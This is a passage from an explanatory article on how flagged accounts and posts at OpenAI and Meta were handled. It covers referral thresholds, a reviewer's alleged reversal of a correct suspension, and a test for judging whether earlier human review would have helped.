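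It is harder to say whether the old threshold was unreasonable given what OpenAI knew at the time. If one in 1,000 similar accounts belonged to a future attacker, referring them all would mean 999 needless police contacts for each attacker. Referring them might still be justified because the possible harm is so great, but that depends on the actual proportion of attackers, which nobody has published. Referring the suspect's account might also have changed little. The Wall Street Journal reports that local police already knew the suspect, had visited the home several times and had temporarily removed guns.

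In another case, a lawsuit alleges that a reviewer reversed a correct automatic decision. OpenAI's software allegedly flagged a man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The next day, a safety team member allegedly reviewed the account, which contained the names of people the man was targeting, and judged the suspension a mistake. If OpenAI used such a decision as a training label, the error could also lower the scores of similar accounts.

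These cases need different remedies from a post that nobody reads.

| Case | Did a person review it in time? | What appears to have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan video on Facebook | No, although users reported it four times | Its score and place in the queue |
| First Tumbler Ridge account | Yes | The referral criteria, or how staff applied them |
| Second Tumbler Ridge account | No, OpenAI found it only after the attack | Detection of banned users who return |
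| Alleged stalker's account | Yes, according to the complaint | The reviewer's decision |

A useful test is to ask what a qualified reviewer would have decided if they had seen the case immediately. Meta's specialists recognized the violation in the Sudan video once they looked, so an earlier review could have prevented much of the delay. An earlier review of the first Tumbler Ridge account under the same criteria would probably have changed nothing. To apply this test, an organisation has to record when software flagged each case, when a person first saw it, and what that person decided and why.
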